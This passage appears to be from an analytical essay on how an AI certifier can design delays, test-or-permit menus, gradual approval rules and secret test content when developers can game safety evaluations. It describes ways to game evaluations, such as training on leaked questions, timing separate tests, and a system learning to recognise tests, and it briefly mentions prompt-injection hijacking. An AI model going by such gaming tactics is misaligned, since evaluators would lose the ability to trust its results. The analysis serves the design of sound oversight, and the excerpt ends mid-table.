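The example with values of 10 and 6 assumed that both developers lose the same amount from each unit of waiting. That fits a person standing in line, who gives up an hour whatever the item is worth. But a company waiting for approval mostly carries on with other work, and it loses because its revenue arrives later.

In that case waiting shrinks the value of deployment by a proportion. If both developers discount the future at the same rate *r*, the payoff becomes

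*BX*e^(−*rW*).

The discounted chance of approval is *X*e^(−*rW*). Each developer's payoff is its own *B* times this number, so developers of safe and unsafe systems both want it to be as large as possible. They will both report honestly only if the discounted chance is the same for either report, which leaves the certifier no better off than when it could only ask.

A delay that halves the value of deployment reduces it from 10 to 5 for the developer with the safe system and from 6 to 3 for the developer with the unsafe one, and both wait. If the certifier also offers an immediate 60% chance of approval, that chance is worth 6 to the first developer and 3.6 to the second, so both switch to it. At 40%, both go back to waiting. No delay is long enough to drive away the developer with the unsafe system, because even a small share of 6 is worth more than nothing.

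Some companies face both kinds of cost, such as those that keep a launch team idle until the decision. The payoff is then *BX*e^(−*rW*) − *cW*, and adding the constraints as before shows that the developer with more to gain must get at least as high a discounted chance. The cost of the idle team makes some sorting possible, but still only by how much developers stand to gain.

Economists have studied this distinction for housing and clinics. *Pricing priorities in waitlists* (Tokarski, 2024) considers two kinds of good, each with its own free waiting list, and people whose only loss from waiting is that they receive the good later. Everyone who values either good at all joins a list. They choose between the lists based on the ratio of their two values, so their choices reveal relative values but not absolute ones.

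Making developers wait can drive away the safe system and keep the unsafe one. Suppose each developer has the computing capacity for only one launch, either at home after a delay or abroad today. Without the delay, the safe system is worth 10 at home and 5 abroad, and the unsafe one is worth 6 at home and 2 abroad. If the delay reduces the value of launching at home to 40%, the developer with the safe system would get 4 by waiting and 5 by going abroad, so it goes abroad. The developer with the unsafe system would get 2.4 by waiting and 2 by going abroad, so it waits. It values approval at home less than the other developer does, but it waits because launching abroad is worth even less to it.

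Tokarski's *Screening with Tolls and Damages* (2025) calls the two kinds of burden tolls and damages. A toll is equally burdensome however much someone values the good, like arriving at a clinic hours before it opens. A damage reduces the good's value, like waiting weeks for the appointment, which is worst for the sickest patients. Tokarski proves that when there is one scarce good and an alternative that everyone values equally, any scheme using damages can be replaced by one that uses only tolls and leaves nobody worse off.

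The earlier example, with values of 10 and 6 at home, shows why if we add that both developers could earn 4 abroad. To send the developer with the unsafe system abroad, a delay must shrink values at home by a third, which leaves the other developer with 6.7. A toll of 2 would have the same effect and leave the other developer with 8. A plain delay would therefore be a poor choice if a certifier wanted to use a burden to separate the developers. And if the alternative is a launch abroad, even successful sorting only moves the unsafe system to another country.

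Tokarski (2026) shows in *Targeting Without Transfers* one way to learn a little about absolute values without money. If the families in greatest need of housing are also the least picky, the housing authority can offer a shorter waiting list to anyone who agrees to take whatever suitable unit becomes available. This relies on a statistical link between need and flexibility. A certifier would need a similar link between flexibility and safety, but the theory includes no such link.

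### If one product ages faster

Developers may also discount at different rates. A model loses value quickly if it will lead its market for only a few months or if its developer expects outsiders to discover a flaw in it. Suppose the unsafe system loses value at a continuous rate of 0.3 per month and the safe one at 0.1. After six months, the unsafe system retains 17% of its value and the safe one 55%.

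The certifier can now offer a choice between certain approval in six months and an immediate draw with a 20% chance of approval. The developer with the safe system waits, and the developer with the unsafe system takes the draw. The initial value of deployment doesn't affect either choice, because each developer compares two fractions of the same amount.

This does separate safe systems from unsafe ones, but the certifier has to approve one unsafe system in five, because a developer with no chance in the draw would wait the six months instead. A longer delay would allow a lower chance, though never zero. With a twelve-month delay the chance could fall to about 3%, but the wait would destroy 70% of the safe system's value to its developer. If the safe system loses value faster than the unsafe one, the choices reverse, and developers with unsafe systems wait for certain approval while those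 with safe systems enter the draw.

### Are safe developers more patient?

A supporter of waiting could reply that developers with safe systems mind delay less, perhaps because they take a longer view of their business. The costs of waiting would then differ too, with *c*ₛ for developers with safe systems and *c*ᵤ for those with unsafe ones. Dividing a developer's payoff by its cost of waiting gives (*B*/*c*)*X* − *W* and doesn't change its choices. The earlier proof applies with *B*/*c* in place of *B*, so the developer with the higher *B*/*c* must get approval at least as often.

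A required wait can therefore separate the two systems even when the unsafe one is worth more to its developer, if the developer of the safe system is patient enough. Suppose the safe system is worth 6 to a developer who loses 0.5 per unit of time, and the unsafe one is worth 10 to a developer who loses 1. The first developer would wait up to 12 units of time and the second up to 10, so a wait of 11 separates them. It leaves the developer of the safe system with only 0.5 of the original 6.

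*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) credits Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) with the point that ordeals improve targeting when they are harder on the people for whom the benefit is not intended. Waiting would meet this condition if developers of safe systems were more patient than developers of unsafe ones, but there are at least two reasons to doubt that they are.

Willingness to wait often depends on wealth. *Equitable screening* (2024) presents a model in which, if two people value a good equally, the poorer one is more willing to wait for it. Among companies, the richer ones are probably more able to wait, because a large firm has income from its other products while a start-up runs out of cash. A long delay would then favour large developers over small ones, regardless of how safe their systems are.

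The other reason is that the cost of waiting may rise with the value of deployment. If one developer's system would earn twice as much per month as another's, each month of delay costs that developer twice as much, and *B*/*c* is the same for both. Waiting then doesn't separate them, just as when delay only postpones revenue. Supporters of the reply would have to show that developers with safe systems are patient for some reason other than having less to lose.

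### What evidence could show

Whether waiting separates safe systems from unsafe ones can in principle be measured. *Comparison of Screening Devices* (Yang, Dworczak and Akbarpour, 2024) describes the ideal experiment for studying an ordeal such as waiting. A researcher would vary the length of the wait and record, at each length, how many people still apply and how much good it does to serve them. For a certifier, the second measurement would be the average safety of the systems whose developers still apply. If that average rose as the wait grew, waiting would be selecting developers with safer systems.

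Measuring safety is the hard part, because developers who drop out may never deploy their systems, and incident reports would then cover only those who stayed. Testing every system before the wait would be practical only with a cheap and accurate test, and a certifier who had one would not need the wait. It would be more sensible to audit a small random sample of applicants in depth, including those who later withdrew. Sales figures and incident records for products already on the market could also show whether dangerous systems tend to earn more, but they would not cover unreleased systems.

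Yang and colleagues warn against reading too much into natural experiments such as the closure of some US Social Security Administration field offices. The burden of applying probably rose more for applicants who lived near those offices than for others. The closures therefore created a different ordeal, and they provide little evidence about what happens when the same ordeal becomes longer for everyone. A backlog that held up only one class of AI systems would raise the same problem.

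Even an ordeal that selects exactly the right people can be a bad one. Yang and colleagues imagine a population with equal numbers of poor, middle-class and rich people, and an agency with enough money to give a dollar to two thirds of them. The agency values a dollar given to a poor person at 3, to a middle-class person at 1 and to a rich person at 0. The costs below follow their example, with specific numbers filled in.

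| Group | Weight on a dollar | Cost per unit of ordeal A | Cost per unit of ordeal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Middle class | 1 | 0.97 | 2 |
| Rich | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One unit of ordeal A targets perfectly by keeping out the rich, but the poor keep only 6 cents of their dollar and the middle class 3 cents. The weighted benefit is 0.07 per member of the population. Half a unit of ordeal B selects the wrong people, since it keeps out the middle class and lets in the rich, but the poor keep almost the whole dollar and the benefit is 0.985. Handing out the money at random yields 0.89, so ordeal A is much worse than no screening.

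For a certifier, the size of the gap in value between safe and unsafe systems matters as well as its direction. If the safe system is worth 10 to its developer and the unsafe one is worth 6, the shortest wait that separates the developers uses up 60% of the safe system's value. If the values are 10 and 9, it uses up 90%. The formal ranking of ordeals by Yang and colleagues doesn't apply directly, because in their model giving someone the good is never harmful. A certifier worried about serious accidents would put far more weight on selecting the right systems than the agency in their model does.

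### Lines for the evaluators' time

Even if there is no limit on approvals, evaluators have limited time. A certifier with a small expert staff will have a queue even if it doesn't set out to make developers wait, and the theory of waiting lists is more useful in that case. The theory was developed for settings such as clinics and call centres, so applying it to AI evaluation is an inference.

A certifier could limit the length of the line, evaluate systems in order of arrival and tell developers only whether to join and stay. Che and Tercieux found this combination best when applicants are all alike. It would leave fewer evaluators idle, and fewer developers would give up midway and launch in another jurisdiction. However, places in line may be hard to keep secret, because few developers build the most advanced systems and they follow one another's release plans closely enough to guess who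 is ahead of them.

The case for first come, first served also depends on how the harm from delay grows with the length of the wait. Che notes that queueing models usually assume each unit of time does the same harm, whereas ordinary discounting would make people prefer a gamble on the length of the wait to a certain wait with the same average. For a developer that discounts at 0.1 per month, a certain wait of six months preserves 55% of the value of deployment, while an even chance of no wait or a full year preserves 65% on average. If delay mainly postpones revenue, developers might do better under a random order, although Che also reports that real customers strongly prefer first come, first served.

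Some developers will threaten to leave. Honarvar, Krysta and Tang (2026), in *Filling Positions Without Transfers*, study an organisation that wants to fill posts of different quality when only the candidates know how good their alternatives are. One of their examples is the Peace Corps, the US volunteer programme, where far more people want to go to some countries than to others. The organisation wants to save the best posts for candidates with good alternatives, because the others will accept worse posts, but then everyone claims to have a good alternative. If *F*(*x*) is the share of candidates whose alternative is worth less than *x*, and 1/*F* is convex, the organisation can do no better than to give everyone the same lottery over posts.

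Suppose a certifier has one evaluation slot per developer, and half the slots are fast. A fast slot is worth 10 to any developer and a slow one 5, while the value of launching elsewhere is evenly spread between 0 and 10. If the certifier assigns all the slots by a single lottery, every developer who draws a fast slot accepts it, and so do half of those who draw a slow one. The certifier fills three quarters of its slots, and under the result of Honarvar and colleagues, no menu of special offers would fill more.

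Kang gives a different argument for a lottery. People who refuse to wait may be busy rather than uninterested, and may have more at stake than those who wait. If the designer knows how willing people are to wait but not how that willingness relates to the value of their time, a lottery without waiting gives applicants the best worst-case guarantee.

A lottery for evaluation slots is much less dangerous than a lottery for approvals, because every system still has to pass the evaluation. But long waits drive away developers with little to gain, and a university group with a safe but unprofitable system may be among the first to leave. A certifier that relies on its evaluation to tell safe systems from unsafe ones has good reason to keep the wait short.

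## Can a test that developers can manipulate do the work of a price?

A test can separate safe systems from unsafe ones even when approval is worth the same to both developers. Safe systems pass more often, so the same offer gives their developers better odds of approval. Waiting cannot separate the two if approval is worth the same to both developers and delay hurts both equally.

The risk of failing a test works like a price. Suppose a safe system passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30%. If approval depends entirely on the test, the developer of the safe system loses 10% of the value of approval on average, and the developer of the unsafe system loses 70%. Gaming the test raises the unsafe system's chance of passing, which reduces the expected loss for the developer who should face the largest one.

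### A hard test or a narrow permit

Suppose the certifier offers every developer a choice:

- Take a hard test. A system that passes gets full deployment, and one that fails gets nothing.
- Skip the test and receive a narrow permit for certain, worth a share *n* of full deployment.

A safe system passes the test with probability 0.9. An unsafe one passes with probability 0.3 + *g*, where *g* is what its developer gains by gaming. If full deployment is worth *B*, the developer with the safe system takes the test when 0.9*B* is at least *nB*, and the developer with the unsafe system takes the permit when *nB* is at least (0.3 + *g*)*B*. The value *B* cancels, and the two separate when

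0.3 + *g* ≤ *n* ≤ 0.9.

The menu, unlike fees or waiting, can therefore still work when an unsafe system is far more profitable than a safe one. Whether it does depends on the share of its value that each system keeps under the permit. If an unsafe system earns most of its money from uses that the permit forbids, its developer will gamble on the test.

The permit must be worth at least 0.4 of full deployment when *g* = 0.1 and at least 0.7 when *g* = 0.4, so more gaming forces the certifier to grant a broader permit. Once *g* exceeds 0.6, the unsafe system passes more often than the safe one and no permit separates them. Anything that lowers *g*, such as keeping the questions secret, lets the certifier offer a narrower permit.

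Retakes, like gaming, raise an unsafe system's chance of passing. If the system passes 40% of the time and its developer may try twice, it passes at least once 64% of the time (assuming the attempts are independent), so the permit must be worth 0.64. Requiring two passes lowers the unsafe system's success rate to 16%, but the certifier then turns away 19% of safe systems instead of 10%. The benefit of requiring a second pass disappears if a system fitted to one test also does well on the next.

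The certifier must also deny the narrow permit to developers who fail the test. Otherwise, taking the test would carry no risk and every developer would take it. But the certifier has to grant the permit to developers who skip the test, even though by choosing it they in effect admit that their systems are unsafe. Like paying developers to withdraw, this rewards companies for building unsafe systems. The menu does offer some protection against honest mistakes, because a developer who wrongly believes its system is safe will take the test and usually fail.

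Safe systems do equally well under the menu and under a hard test for everyone, so the comparison depends on the unsafe ones. Suppose an unsafe system does 100 units of harm to the public under full deployment. With *g* = 0.1, testing everyone lets 40% of unsafe systems through, so the average harm is 40 units per unsafe system. The menu gives every unsafe system a permit that must be worth at least 40% as much to its developer as full deployment. With the narrowest permit that works, the menu leads to less harm only if narrowing the scope reduces harm by a larger proportion than it reduces profit. Keeping the system out of biology laboratories might do that, but only limiting the number of customers might not, since one customer may be enough to cause the worst accident.

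### Menus in university admissions

*Optimal assignment mechanisms with imperfect verification* (Pereyra and Silva, 2023) studies a similar menu for allocating places of high and low quality, such as university places. Everyone prefers the high-quality places, and the planner sees only an imperfect signal of each applicant's type, such as an exam grade. In the best scheme, applicants choose a track before they know their grade. Each track has two thresholds. A grade above the upper threshold earns a high-quality place, a grade between the two earns a low-quality place, and a grade below the lower threshold earns no place.

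Stronger applicants choose tracks whose two thresholds lie close together. These tracks make it easier to get a good place but also easier to end up with nothing, and only applicants who expect a high grade will accept that risk. The hard test and the narrow permit are the two extremes. *Optimal object assignment mechanisms with imperfect type verification* (Pereyra and Silva, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of Hungary, where students choose between a normal final exam and a harder one that can earn extra points towards university admission.

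The results support being strict with those who fail. If the planner must give everyone at least a lower-quality place, the tracks become useless and the planner can do no better than to use grades alone. The same is true if all places are of equal quality, so a certifier that can only approve or refuse gains nothing from offering a menu of tracks.

But the proof that tracks are optimal relies on a shortage of good places. With enough of them, this planner would give one to everybody, whereas a certifier limits full deployment because unsafe systems do harm. The conditions under which the two types of developer separate don't depend on this shortage. Applicants in the model also cannot influence their signals, so *g* is in effect zero.

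### Setting the mark too high on purpose

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how to design a test when applicants can secretly alter what goes into it, as carmakers have done with emissions tests. Each applicant has a true score *s*, which is also the net benefit to society of approving it, so the certifier wants to approve every applicant with a score above 0. Every applicant values approval at 1, whatever its score, and can pass itself off as having a higher score at a cost that grows with the gap between the false score and the true one.

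In one of their examples, true scores are spread evenly between −3 and 2, and raising a score by *d* costs the developer γ*d*/(1 + *d*), where a higher γ makes gaming more costly. If γ is 2 and the certifier sets the pass mark at 0, gaming is worthwhile for any developer whose system needs less than one extra point. Systems with true scores between −1 and 0 therefore pass, and a third of approved systems are unsafe.

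If the certifier sets the mark at 1 instead, the developer of a system below 0 would have to raise its score by more than a point, which costs more than approval is worth. A system between 0 and 1 needs less than a point, so its developer games the test and passes. The certifier ends up approving every system above 0 and none below. Developers of safe systems that score below 1 have to game the test because the mark must be too high for unsafe systems to reach even with gaming.

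Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that every optimal test in their model leads some qualified applicants to game it, except when only two scores are possible, so that no applicant lies between the unsafe ones and the mark. The revelation principle, by which an honest procedure should do just as well, fails here because gaming takes effort, and sparing safe developers that effort also makes gaming easier for unsafe ones. If the certifier approved an honest score of 0.5, a developer whose system is at −0.4 would need to fake only 0.9 points instead of 1.4, and would do so.

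If gaming is easier, no pass mark is high enough to prevent it. With γ = 1.3, faking a rise from 0 to the top score of 2 uses up only 87% of the value of approval. The certifier then sets the pass mark at 2 and also gives honest systems just below 0 a 13% chance of approval, which equals what they would gain by gaming. This chance falls to zero at a score of −1.33. Like the narrow permit, it keeps these systems from gaming their way to certain approval. With γ = 1, the certifier must also refuse a fifth of safe systems, because otherwise very unsafe ones would game the test too. If gaming is effortless and undetectable, the test provides no information.

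The scheme burdens developers even when it works perfectly for the certifier. With γ = 2, gaming uses up an average of 61% of the value of approval for developers with true scores between 0 and 1. A scrupulous developer with a safe system at 0.5 would refuse to game, and would therefore fail. The certifier can reduce this problem by approving ungamed scores of 0.5 a third of the time, which leaves that developer as well off as one who games.

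The certifier also needs to know how much gaming costs. If it sets the mark at 1 because it believes γ is 2, but γ is 1.5, faking two points costs exactly as much as approval is worth. Every system between −1 and 0 then passes, as it would under the naive mark.

More fundamentally, gaming an AI evaluation may not take more effort when the system is less safe. It may if the developer has to train the system to behave well in many test situations. But if the developer has obtained the questions and trains the system on the answers, the effort may be about the same for any system. Raising the pass mark then adds the same burden for safe and unsafe systems, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

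### If the certifier can detect gaming

Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a certifier that can see how applicants game the test. If it can commit to refusing anyone who games it, that is enough to achieve the ideal outcome. The problem is harder when one body runs the test and another, which is not bound by such a commitment, decides on approval.

The testing body can then use three grades instead of two. Suppose that 40% of systems are safe, that approving an unsafe system does as much harm as approving a safe one does good, and that gaming takes no money or effort. Safe systems receive a high grade two thirds of the time and a middle grade otherwise. Unsafe systems receive a middle grade two ninths of the time and a low grade otherwise. Half of the systems with a middle grade are then safe, which is just enough for approval.

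If the developer disguises unsafe systems as safe ones, more of them land in the middle group, and the deciding body sees this and stops approving that group. The developer wins more approvals through high grades but loses those for the middle group. In this example the two effects exactly cancel, so the developer gains nothing by cheating and honesty is optimal. The public gets two thirds of the benefit of a perfect test, even though gaming takes no effort or money. This works only if detection is good enough to reveal how often the developer cheats.

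### An approval rule that nobody needs to game

In *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) look for the best rule under which nobody has a reason to game. They circulated earlier drafts under the name "fraud-proof". Let *α*(*s*) be the chance of approval at score *s*, and *c*(*t*|*s*) the cost of turning a true *s* into an apparent *t*. Honesty is optimal for everyone if, for every pair of scores,

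*α*(*t*) − *α*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*t*|*s*).

A pass mark violates this because the chance of approval jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, and somebody is always just below it. The chance has to rise gradually. In the example with γ = 2, the formula gives a rule that refuses everyone below −0.5, approves everyone above 0.5, and follows an S-shaped curve in between.

| True score | Pass mark at 0 | Pass mark at 1 | Gradual rule |
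|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | Passes by gaming | Fails | Fails |
| −0.25 | Passes by gaming | Fails | 17% chance |
| 0.25 | Passes | Passes by gaming | 83% chance |
| 0.75 | Passes | Passes by gaming | Passes |
| 1.5 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Faking a rise from −0.25 to 0.25 increases a developer's chance of approval by 67 percentage points, but the developer loses 0.67 by doing so and gains nothing overall.

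The gradual rule leads to some mistakes that the high mark avoids, but mostly among systems near 0, where mistakes matter least. Society loses 1.4% of the benefit it would get from the high mark, while developers as a group are 44% better off because they stop spending on gaming. With γ = 1.5, Perez-Richet and Skreta put the loss at 4.4% and the developers' gain at 209%. They also prove that no developer is worse off under the gradual rule if faking has economies of scale, as it does here.

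Gaming can also harm others. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite a 20% to 40% fall in organ donations after a German scandal in which transplant providers manipulated the allocation of livers. If every unit that developers spend on gaming also does one unit of damage to others, the gradual rule in the table is better overall than any rule that induces gaming. These results don't assume that approvals are scarce, but the paper shows how to adapt the rule if they are.

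Under the honest rule, the certifier must approve the system about 17% of the time even though it knows the true score is −0.25. It could replace this lottery with a limited deployment worth 17% of full deployment to the developer, which gives the developer the same incentive. But if unsafe systems could cause catastrophic harm, even a limited deployment may be too dangerous.

The rule also depends on small lies being costly. If the cost of faking a score is the square of the distance faked, a small lie costs almost nothing, and a developer can always gain by raising its score slightly. The best rule that keeps developers honest is then to approve everyone or no one. Choosing a flattering prompt format for an AI evaluation may be a lie of this kind, in which case a certifier may have to tolerate some gaming. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) also studies the best rules for quadratic costs,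 and finds that in several leading settings they can depend on the observed score alone.

### Faking or improving

A developer who trains its system to pass a safety test may also make it safer. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2023) studies applicants who can improve but cannot fake improvement, and finds that an ordinary pass mark is optimal for them. A gradual rule would encourage those above the mark to improve further, but it would turn away some who had already made the effort, and others would not try. The result holds whether or not places are limited. It assumes that the effort required rises with the square of the improvement, and that applicants become rarer at higher scores in the range that matters.

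When there are several criteria, the order of the tests also matters. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, consider a certifier with two criteria whose priority is to avoid approving anyone unqualified. If applicants can only fake meeting the criteria, the certifier should use tests stricter than its real criteria and give them in a fixed order. If applicants really improve, it should test for its real criteria and give both tests at once.

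Suppose an AI system must refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. If the tests take place a week apart, the developer can make the system very cautious for the first and very permissive for the second. It may pass both without ever meeting both criteria at the same time. Testing one version on both criteria prevents this, and if the developer's changes are genuine, any system that passes is qualified.

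Separate tests help the certifier screen applicants who fake, even though they also make faking easier. The certifier needs strict tests to keep out unqualified applicants, but strict tests shut out some qualified ones too. If applicants can fake one criterion at a time, more of the qualified ones can pass, and the tests are still strict enough to keep the unqualified out.

A certifier may not know which of the two conflicting recommendations applies, because the same training run can teach a system both to behave safely and to recognise the test. The certifier could compare the gain on the test with the gain on tasks the developer had no reason to prepare for. If most of the gain carries over to those tasks, an ordinary pass mark set at the real standard is the better choice.

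### Why more testing may not help

Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, show that the threat of gaming limits how intensively a certifier can test. Their main example is an employee on probation, but the model also fits a developer under evaluation. At each moment the certifier can approve the system, refuse it or keep testing, and it cannot commit to what it will do later.

The certifier chooses how often two kinds of conclusive result arrive. A pass reveals good behaviour and leads to approval, and a fail reveals bad behaviour and leads to refusal. A safe system always behaves well, and the developer of an unsafe system can make it behave well too, at a cost of *c* per month. If the developer does so, both systems produce the same results and the certifier learns nothing. Testing is therefore informative only if it is weak enough that the developer chooses not to game it.

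Say that approval is worth 1 to that developer, refusal −1, and its current position *v*. If passes arrive at rate *a* and fails at rate *b*, gaming brings a chance *a* of gaining 1 − *v* and removes a chance *b* of losing *v* + 1. The developer refrains only if

*a*(1 − *v*) + *b*(*v* + 1) ≤ *c*.

Cetemen and Dilmé call this limit an information budget. With *c* = 1.5 and *v* = −0.5, the certifier can look for passes at a rate of one per month, look for fails at a rate of three per month, or mix the two. If the cost of gaming halves, so do these rates.

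The certifier usually uses the whole budget to look for one kind of result, either passes or failures. When the unsafe system's prospects are poor, its developer has little to lose, so the certifier can look hard for failures without provoking gaming. When the unsafe system's prospects are better, the certifier looks for passes instead. Looking for passes clears safe systems sooner but leaves unsafe ones waiting, while looking for failures rejects unsafe systems sooner but leaves safe ones waiting.

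In this model, testing delays decisions but causes no wrong ones. Errors occur when the certifier decides without testing, which is more common when gaming costs the developer little. Suppose that approving a safe system is worth 1 to the certifier and approving an unsafe one −1. Testing is then worthwhile only if gaming costs the developer more than four times what testing costs the certifier per month. If testing costs 0.25 per month and gaming costs less than 1, the certifier does best to decide immediately, based on what it already believes. Real evaluations are rarely conclusive, but Cetemen and Dilmé find that their equilibria still hold when the certifier can also use certain kinds of imperfect test.

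### Making applicants compete

Contest models apply only when approvals are limited, unlike the models of faking, improving and repeated testing. In *Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling*, Li and Qiu (2023) study applicants who compete for a limited number of items by producing costly signals. The planner has already decided which types of applicant should get the items and wants to keep their signaling costs down.

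Li and Qiu show that it can backfire for the planner to ask all applicants for their type first and demand proof only from the likely winner. A planner might do this to avoid making everyone produce a signal when most will lose. In their example, two applicants want one item worth 1, and each is equally likely to be weak (type 0) or strong (type ½). Sending a signal above one's type reduces an applicant's payoff by half the square of the gap.

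In a simple contest, strong applicants send a signal of 1, which reduces their payoff by ⅛. Sending the same signal would reduce a weak applicant's payoff by ½, which cancels the gain from winning more often. A strong applicant's average payoff is 0.625. If only the likely winner has to send the signal, a weak applicant who lies loses nothing when the planner picks the other applicant. The planner must then demand a signal of about 1.41, and a strong applicant's average payoff falls to 0.44.

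Contests of this kind are provably best when stronger applicants are willing to send a higher signal than weaker ones to be certain of what they will have to send. In practice, the planner can use a coarse ranking, which sorts applicants into a few tiers and ignores small differences within each, so applicants don't spend effort edging ahead of close rivals.

Approvals do not have to be scarce, so a certifier should use such a contest, if at all, only to allocate something that is scarce, such as early evaluation slots.

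### When refusal is the worst penalty

A certifier that could check every claim perfectly before deciding would not need fines. It could ask developers whether their systems are safe, check the answers and refuse anyone who lied. Pereyra and Silva point out that this fails once checks are imperfect, because the weakest applicant would rather lie and have a small chance of being believed than tell the truth and get the worst outcome for certain.

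*Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a setting in which several applicants compete for one prize, such as a job, and the employer learns the winner's quality only after hiring. The employer can then impose a limited penalty, and an earlier version of the paper gives dismissal as an example. With many applicants, the employer should shortlist everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then pick from the shortlist at random. With few applicants, it should choose the one who makes the highest claim, but limit how high and how low claims can go.

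The shortlist only makes sense when applicants compete for a prize, but the reason for including weaker applicants applies to certification too. An applicant who wins by lying benefits until the lie is discovered, so weak applicants need some chance of winning honestly. Suppose the certifier later discovers that a system is unsafe and withdraws approval, so the developer loses a share *ℓ* of the value of full deployment. In the menu with the hard test, gambling on the test is then worth (0.3 + *g*)(1 − *ℓ*) to a developer with an unsafe system, and the narrow permit must be worth at least as much. If *g* = 0.4 and approval is withdrawn after the product has made half its earnings, the permit must be worth at least 0.35 instead of 0.7.

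The threat of withdrawal can therefore make up for a good deal of gaming, without reducing the deployment of safe systems as long as the certifier never withdraws approval from one by mistake. But the threat works only if the certifier discovers that a system is unsafe soon enough. A developer that earns most of a model's revenue in the first few months loses little when the certifier withdraws approval a year later.

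## Does keeping the test secret stop developers from fitting their systems to it?

A certifier makes its test harder to game if it keeps the questions secret but publishes the topics they cover, as school exams do. It can offer a narrower permit to developers who skip the test.

A certifier can also hide which areas the test covers or how much each one counts, in the hope that developers will work on all of them. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when this approach succeeds and traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they could not predict which part the examiners would choose.

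### Why uncertainty spreads effort

In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks. Some workers find the first task easier and others the second, and only the worker knows which. Effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome for the worker as effort on the easier one. Pay rises linearly with measured performance on each task.

If the employer announces equal pay for both tasks, each worker does only the task they find easier. Higher pay for the harder task would correct this, but the employer doesn't know which task each worker finds harder. Offering a choice of two pay rules doesn't help, because each worker prefers the rule that pays more for the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of such rules gets both types of worker to do both tasks if workers know the rules in advance.

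The employer can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task to pay for. A worker who has done only one task now faces a gamble, and a risk-averse worker will reduce the risk by doing some of both. If the worker does both tasks, the gap between the two efforts is

ln λ / (*rβ*),

where *r* measures the worker's aversion to risk and *β* is the rate of pay. Suppose the harder task costs 20% more and *β* is 1. With *r* = 4, the worker puts 55% of the effort into the easier task. With *r* = 1, the share is 71%. Below about 0.4, the worker accepts the gamble and ignores the harder task altogether.

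Risk-averse workers also demand higher pay for taking part in a gamble, so secrecy has a cost. An announced pay rule is better for the employer if any of the following holds:

- The employer knows which task the worker finds easier, or the worker finds both equally easy.
- The worker is not averse enough to risk to do both tasks.
- The employer doesn't care enough about balance. An extra unit of effort on the neglected task must be worth more than λ times as much to the employer as one on the favoured task.

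Secrecy is provably better in some extreme cases, if the employer cares enough about balance between the tasks. One is when workers only slightly prefer one task to the other. Another is when they are very averse to risk and the employer measures performance precisely. These results compare only simple pay rules. A complicated announced rule could do at least as well as the coin toss, but workers might not understand it.

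Risk aversion cannot make a developer spread its work across areas if the certifier only approves or refuses. With only two possible outcomes, the developer wants the highest possible chance of approval, however much it dislikes risk. Ederer and colleagues note that the coin toss would also fail to balance effort in a related model where each task either succeeds or fails. But a developer that doesn't know which area the certifier will test still has reason to work on several if returns diminish, so that the first month of work on an area raises the chance of passing more than the sixth does.

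### Testing for dangers the certifier doesn't know about

Ederer and colleagues assume that the employer knows both tasks. A certifier may not even know everything that matters. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, study an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks on which a model should do well. A task here is anything that gives a model a score, from a single question to a whole benchmark. The game has three steps:

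1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and how it will score them.
2. The developer sees these rules and decides which model to build.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and the developer receives the score. Society receives the model's average performance on all tasks, weighted by how much each one matters.

Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome unless the evaluator knows every relevant task. The developer builds the model that scores best on the published tasks, but that model may do badly on a missing task that another model does well on. If the missing task matters enough, society would have preferred the other model.

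An example shows how secrecy helps. A certifier tests whether a system refuses dangerous requests. The developer knows that instructions hidden in a web page can also hijack the system, a danger the certifier hasn't thought of. The two dangers matter equally to society. The developer has a fixed budget for safety training, and the system's score in each area is the square root of the share of the budget spent on it.

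If the certifier announces that it will test refusals, the developer spends its whole budget on them. The system then scores 1 on refusals and 0 on hijacking, an average of 0.5. If the certifier keeps the area secret and the developer thinks the two are equally likely, the developer splits its budget and the system scores 0.71 on both. Secrecy therefore makes the system safer against hijacking, which the certifier could not have tested.

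This works only because the developer overestimates the certifier, and only if the developer knows about the danger. Truong and colleagues think developers are often well informed, and mention OpenAI's investment in benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. But a developer that pays for a benchmark may also get to see its contents.

They then bound how much society loses when the developer's beliefs are wrong. Let *μ*(*f*) be the weight of task *f* in society's average, and *π*(*f*) the chance that the developer gives it of being the task drawn. The distance between the two, called total variation or TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences. Let *B* be the largest difference that any two models can show on a single task. If the evaluator draws one task at random from those it knows, the loss is at most

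4*B* · TV(*μ*, *π*).

If the developer in the example thinks there is an 80% chance that the certifier will test refusals, its belief is 0.3 away from society's even weights. The developer then spends 94% of its budget on refusals, and the average score falls from 0.71 to 0.61, a loss of 0.10. The bound allows a loss of 1.2, which is more than the largest possible loss.

The factor of 4 can be reduced to 2. Let *d*(*f*) be the amount by which society's favourite model beats the developer's choice on task *f*. The developer chose the model with the best average under *π*, so the average of *d* under *π* cannot be positive. The loss is the average of *d* under *μ*, so it is at most the sum of (*μ*(*f*) − *π*(*f*))*d*(*f*). Each *d*(*f*) is at most *B* in absolute value, so the loss is at most 2*B* · TV(*μ*, *π*). In the example this bound is 0.6, which is still loose but does rule out some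 possible losses.

### How the secret leaks

A developer that sees the tasks after each test will gradually learn what the certifier tests. Suppose the developer in the example starts with even beliefs and updates them by a standard rule. After *m* tests, all on refusals, it expects the next test to be on refusals with probability (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2).

| Tests seen so far | Believed chance of a refusal test | Refusal score | Hijacking score | Average |
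|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
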